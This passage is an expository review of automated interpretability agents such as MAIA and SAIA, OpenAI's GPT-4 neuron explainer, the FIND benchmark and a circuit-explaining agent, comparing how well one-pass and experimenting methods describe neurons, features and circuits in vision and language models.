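The GPT-4V row is the most interesting control because it uses the same model as MAIA without the experiments, and its accuracy is 0.147 lower. Some of that gap may come from different rules for selecting neurons. For the two description methods, the researchers kept every neuron whose description mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds, while MAIA had stricter instructions to reject any neuron that responded to more than one breed.

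MAIA's prompt also gave it a lot of help. It listed the four breeds and the five environments, and defined a neuron as spurious if it depended on anything unrelated to dogs, but did not specify which background went with which breed. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cue to suspect would have a harder task.

In a more exploratory experiment, MAIA looked for biases in ResNet-152 by treating the score for one ImageNet class as a neuron. For "labrador retriever", it found the classifier likely to mislabel black labradors, according to MIT CSAIL. For "flagpole", it found no clear preference. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the experiment finds only broad categories of failure, and they did not measure how many biases MAIA missed.

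### Where MAIA fails

Some of MAIA's errors come from its tools. The editing model may leave an object in place when told to remove it, or change the wrong thing. The image generator handles negative requests, such as a flagpole without a flag, badly and may attach a color or other attribute to the wrong object. MAIA can then draw a false conclusion from an image that doesn't show what it requested. The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, which reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

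Other errors come from how MAIA reasons about its results. In one run, it generated a single underwater image that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had. It then wrote an overly specific description without testing other underwater scenes or anything more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. The prompt may contribute to the problem, because it includes an instruction to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than before, even though an image that unexpectedly fails to activate the neuron is often more useful.

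The researchers conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

MAIA also depended on GPT-4V. In 2024, the researchers tried replacing it with the open model LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and both copied example code from the documentation. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Weaker models are less of an obstacle now. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds and a shortened prompt for vision-language models that run locally.

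### SAIA: checking the conclusion

SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, addresses MAIA's tendency to stop too early. Its narrower task is to find the visual attributes that a model relies on to recognize a given object. For example, a vase detector might rely on flowers. Li and colleagues built SAIA on MAIA's tools, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4V.

SAIA first experiments as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty contain the object, but only the first ten have the attribute. An image generator makes the images and the subject model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it receives the images and scores, along with ten real exemplars, and starts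 a new round of experiments. The prompt for the new round attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist".

In one case, SAIA concluded that a model recognized teddy bears better in educational settings. The check showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to interaction with children. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches the limit of ten, SAIA returns the conclusion that best predicted the scores. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

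### The 130-model benchmark

To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors, each of which relies on a chosen attribute. The attributes fall into 18 types, including color, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, a bird detector that relies on background might give a full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird elsewhere.

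The researchers tested a strong reliance (α = 0.9) and a weaker one (α = 0.5). Their paper defines α as the number that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing. By that definition, 0.9 would be the weaker setting, but they report it as the stronger.

The researchers compared SAIA with a MILAN-style method, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and a group of ten such agents from which they kept the most predictive answer. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than all three at both strengths, and generally improved from round to round. However, this measure was almost the same as SAIA's own check, which used ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, so SAIA was working toward the measure it was graded on. The ten-agent group partly controls for this, because the researchers chose its answer by the same measure and it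 still did worse.

In a separate comparison that did not depend on generated images, GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the true one and picked the closer in meaning. When reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor, where 50% would mean no preference. The self-check seems to help, but only modestly on this measure.

SAIA also did worse on detectors that reversed a stereotype, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly to suits worn by women. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases limit the hypotheses it proposes. The image generator has a similar bias and almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. In a test on a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, SAIA found this reliance regardless of how often the generator drew men. It needed more rounds when the generator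 mostly drew men, because it had few pictures of women for comparison.

### Two attributes at once

Another ten models relied on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five required either one.

| Models that need | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both attributes | MAIA | 0% | 80% | 20% |
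| Either attribute | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each group has only five models, so 80% means four models and 20% means one, and the exact percentages matter little. The difference between the groups makes sense given how the check works. If a model needs both wood and a beach to give a high score, the conclusion "wooden benches" wrongly predicts high scores for wooden benches indoors, and SAIA starts again when the scores are low. If either attribute is enough, that prediction is correct, and the conclusion fails only if one of the non-wooden benches happens to be on a beach. A half-right conclusion can therefore pass. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. In one such case, its answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both attributes but names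 neither.

### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. In CLIP, it found that pictures matched "teacher" better when they showed a classroom and "scientist" better when they showed a traditional laboratory. In an autonomous-driving version of the object detector YOLOv8, it found higher scores for pedestrians near crosswalks and for bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

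The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute to check that the effects were not artifacts of the image generator. Each cell shows the average score with the attribute, then without it.

| Model and object | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
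| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go the same way in real photographs, but their sizes change a lot. The gaps for "teacher" and "wine glass" nearly vanish, while those for YOLOv8 grow. The pedestrian result would matter most in practice, since a car also has to detect people who cross outside crosswalks. But real photographs with and without crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrian is, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.07 may not be due to the crosswalk alone. The generated images control for such differences somewhat better, and they show a drop from 0.54 to 0.33.

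## Does experimenting help? OpenAI's explainer, FIND and a test on circuits

SAIA's results suggest that an agent describes a model better when it runs experiments and has to check its conclusion. Results on language models and artificial functions are more mixed. OpenAI's 2023 neuron explainer, a one-pass method, produces many poor explanations, and testing them against new examples improves them. In FIND, the MIT group's benchmark, experiments helped with one kind of function but not another. In the group's 2026 study of language models, an agent did about as well as a one-pass baseline.

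### OpenAI's explainer

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron in a text model has one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The researchers run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 reads excerpts from this group, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation such as "color-related words".
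2. **Simulate.** A language model reads the explanation and some other excerpts, without the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

This is a predictive test, so an explanation earns nothing for merely sounding like one a person would write. There is also a causal version, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measure how far its output shifts. They compare this with the shift when they replace every activation with the neuron's average:

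ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with average activation)

A score of 1 means the model's output doesn't change, and 0 means the explanation is no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151 and notes that scores in most layers cluster near 0. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models. More capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations, though GPT-4 still did worse than people.

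Part of the problem may be the neurons themselves. In one layer, the researchers searched for weighted mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. These mixtures scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. Some of the gain comes from optimizing the score directly, but the result suggests that GPT-4 can explain components well when they have simple meanings.

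OpenAI also tried a limited form of experimentation. GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation. OpenAI reports that this raised scores, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the gain. In the longer term, OpenAI wants models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses", which is close to what MAIA does.

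### How it compares with MILAN and MAIA

| | MILAN | OpenAI's explainer | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Image networks | GPT-2 XL | Image networks |
| Evidence | 15 exemplars with highlighted regions | Text excerpts with an activation for each token | Exemplars, plus images it generates and edits |
| Training for the task | 60,000 human descriptions | None | None |
| Main test | Agreement with human descriptions | Correlation between simulated and real activations | Activations on images generated to fit the description |

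Schwettmann and colleagues call OpenAI's method "MILAN-type" because both systems describe examples that they didn't select, but this doesn't show that MILAN inspired it. The OpenAI paper credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons and William Saunders with the simulation score, and its acknowledgments include nobody from the MIT group. There is clearer evidence that OpenAI's work influenced MIT's. FIND cites OpenAI's explainer as a model for its non-interactive baseline, and Atkinson and Feucht present MAIA as an extension of that explainer.

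OpenAI's scoring method also works for vision. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, as the simulator. Descriptions from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all predicted activations poorly. The paper promotes a competing method, but its result agrees with MILAN's low scores in other predictive tests.

### Errors in the most confident explanations

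Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 high-scoring explanations, those with a score of at least 0.8. They checked when each neuron fires (the observational mode) and how it affects the model's answers (the intervention mode).

For the observational mode, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fit each explanation. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fit the explanation. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fit the explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the inputs on which the neuron fired (recall). The combined F1 score was 0.56. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0, so the explanations carry information, but they are often wrong. For example, one neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

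The recall test may have been a little too strict. It counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low threshold doesn't explain the poor precision, because even a weak activation counted as a success there.

Explanations like this can score well because of how OpenAI chose its test excerpts. Five of the ten strongly activate the neuron and five are random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but the score suffers only if "2001" turns up in the excerpts. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

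1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

At one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the test will almost always miss the error. A test that deliberately includes "2001" will find it.

In the intervention mode, the researchers chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb or naming a capital city. They took the neurons whose explanations named the concept, replaced their activations with those from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons for numbers had somewhat more.

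No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron might have failed this test. But the researchers also selected groups of neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, and those groups had much stronger effects. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons affected the model's behavior.

Huang and colleagues also question whether English is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language.

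### FIND: functions with known answers

Some of the tasks in FIND, which the MIT group released in 2023, ask for code. The benchmark contains 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 functions on strings of text, and a smaller set that imitates parts of language models. In that last set, "entity" functions return a high value for words associated with a concept, such as road transport. "Relation" functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some of these have an exception, for example returning "undefined" for countries in Asia.

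Along with FIND, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the first automated interpretability agent. It can't see a function's code but can run the function on inputs of its choice. One of the functions was

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The function stays near 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around 5.7, and stays near 0.7 after that. An agent running on GPT-4 found both flat stretches and then tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop. The outputs included 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. The agent nevertheless reported that the drop was between −6 and 0. It had run a suitable experiment and misread the result.

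The researchers compared three approaches on the entity and relation functions. The one-pass method received ten inputs and their outputs, the agent started with nothing, and a third version of the agent started with the same ten examples and could then experiment. To score a description, another language model used it to pick the correct example out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33. These are the results with GPT-4:

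| Functions | One-pass, with examples | Agent, no examples | Agent, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The first two columns are not a fair test of experimentation, because two of the ten examples were always relevant to the function, while the agent without examples had to find relevant inputs itself. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*.

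The first and third columns make a better comparison because both methods had the same examples. Experiments did not raise the score on entities but raised it by 0.18 on relations. A few good examples may be enough to identify a concept but may not include the exceptions to a rule. This is a guess, because the one-pass score combines relations with and without exceptions.

The agent did much worse when it had to describe functions exactly, in code. Its code was accurate enough for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its English descriptions of the same string functions scored 0.82, which shows that the language test accepts imprecise descriptions. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed a small region where the function behaved differently. Weaker models had more basic problems. Llama-2, for example, often invented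 outputs without running the function.

### An agent that explains circuits

FIND's functions are artificial, but the group's 2026 study, by Haklay and colleagues, examined circuits in real language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. Most of the components in this study are attention heads, which move information between tokens.

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others steer attention away from "John", and a third group, called name movers, then copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

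The researchers took six such analyses from published papers, each covering between 8 and 64 components. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and had to work out what each one does. It could write new prompts, see which tokens a head attends to, convert a component's output into the words it makes more likely, and replace that output with the one from a different prompt. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

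The one-pass baseline also used Claude Opus 4.1. It received results from all the agent's tools on a fixed set of prompts and wrote its explanation without further experiments. GPT-5 judged which of the published explanations each answer matched. Both systems did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts, and the agent did about as well as the baseline.

### Why matching published answers is a weak test

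Haklay and colleagues argue that this comparison is less informative than it looks, partly because the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't find this consistently, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

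Another problem is that the models may have memorized the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles, although it had never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. For another task, Claude showed no sign of having memorized the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

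The test also does not score the quality of the research. For example, the agent tried sentences with companies instead of people to see whether a head's behavior carried over. The one-pass baseline could not run such experiments, but it receives the same score if it reaches the same answer.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers added noise to the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit:

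noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance. It may still have helped at lower noise levels, or enough of the real pattern may have remained for Claude to read.

### Checking by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely affect the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and measure the change in the model's predictions for the next token. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes:

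distance = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

The silhouette score measures how well the heads are grouped, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The table gives average scores for the five tasks in this test.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
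| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping but usually fall well short of the published groups. The agent does better on two tasks and worse on three, mostly by no more than the variation between runs, so this test doesn't show that experimenting helps either.

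The check evaluates only how a system groups the heads, so a correct group with a completely wrong description would still score well. Two heads that have little effect on the output could also look interchangeable even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Why SAIA's gains can still be real

SAIA's predictions beat those of both a MILAN-style method and a MAIA-style agent. This seems to conflict with the circuit study, but the one-pass methods in the two studies had very different evidence. A MILAN-style method works only from exemplars, so experiments can add a lot. The circuit baseline already had results from causal experiments and lacked only the ability to choose the next experiment.

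The circuit answers were also easier to guess than SAIA's. Each circuit task had between two and seven published roles to match, and Claude had learned about at least one of the circuits in training. SAIA had to find an attribute that the researchers had planted in a new model, so Claude could not have memorized the answer, although stereotypes sometimes helped it guess.

Part of SAIA's gain comes from its self-check rather than from experimentation itself, since it beat a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. SAIA has to predict the scores of new images before it can stop early, while the circuit agent decides for itself when it has proved its hypothesis. However, SAIA's main measure probably exaggerates the gain.

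### Other comparisons

Many recent comparisons use features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. An SAE is an extra network that splits a model's activations into a larger set of features, ideally with one meaning each. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the SPAR research program in fall 2025, found that 38% of explanations from Delphi, a one-pass system, failed in some way. They built an agent with tools for causal experiments to fix these failures, but it scored about the same as Delphi. Like Haklay and colleagues, they ask whether the agent is too weak or the scores can't detect an improvement.

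Other studies favor repeated testing. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (2026) describes an agent that tests competing hypotheses with targeted prompts, and reports better explanations than a one-pass method on Google's Gemma-2 models. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into separate meanings and revises the explanation of each one against the neuron's real activations. It reports finding meanings that had gone unnoticed. Random excerpts fail to catch explanations that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) notes that such explanations are common, and addresses this by revising explanations and testing them on near misses.

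Choi and colleagues at the startup Transluce, including Schwettmann, describe explainers that need many rounds as expensive. Their system instead writes 25 descriptions of each neuron from the texts that activate it most, then keeps the one that best predicts its activations on other texts. In an example with five candidates, the best description scored 0.86 and the others 0.28 or lower. It correctly identified word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "CAB".

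They used this method on all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a sample of 100 neurons, its descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could also use the score to revise descriptions. The researchers had trained the simulator on similar machine-written descriptions, which may have favored their system, but their system also scored higher than the expert with an ordinary simulator, 0.38 to 0.34. These tests use mostly high-activation texts, so they share some of the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's score.

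The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. A typical three-round SAIA run costs around $1, and at that price, covering the same model with an agent would cost over $450,000.
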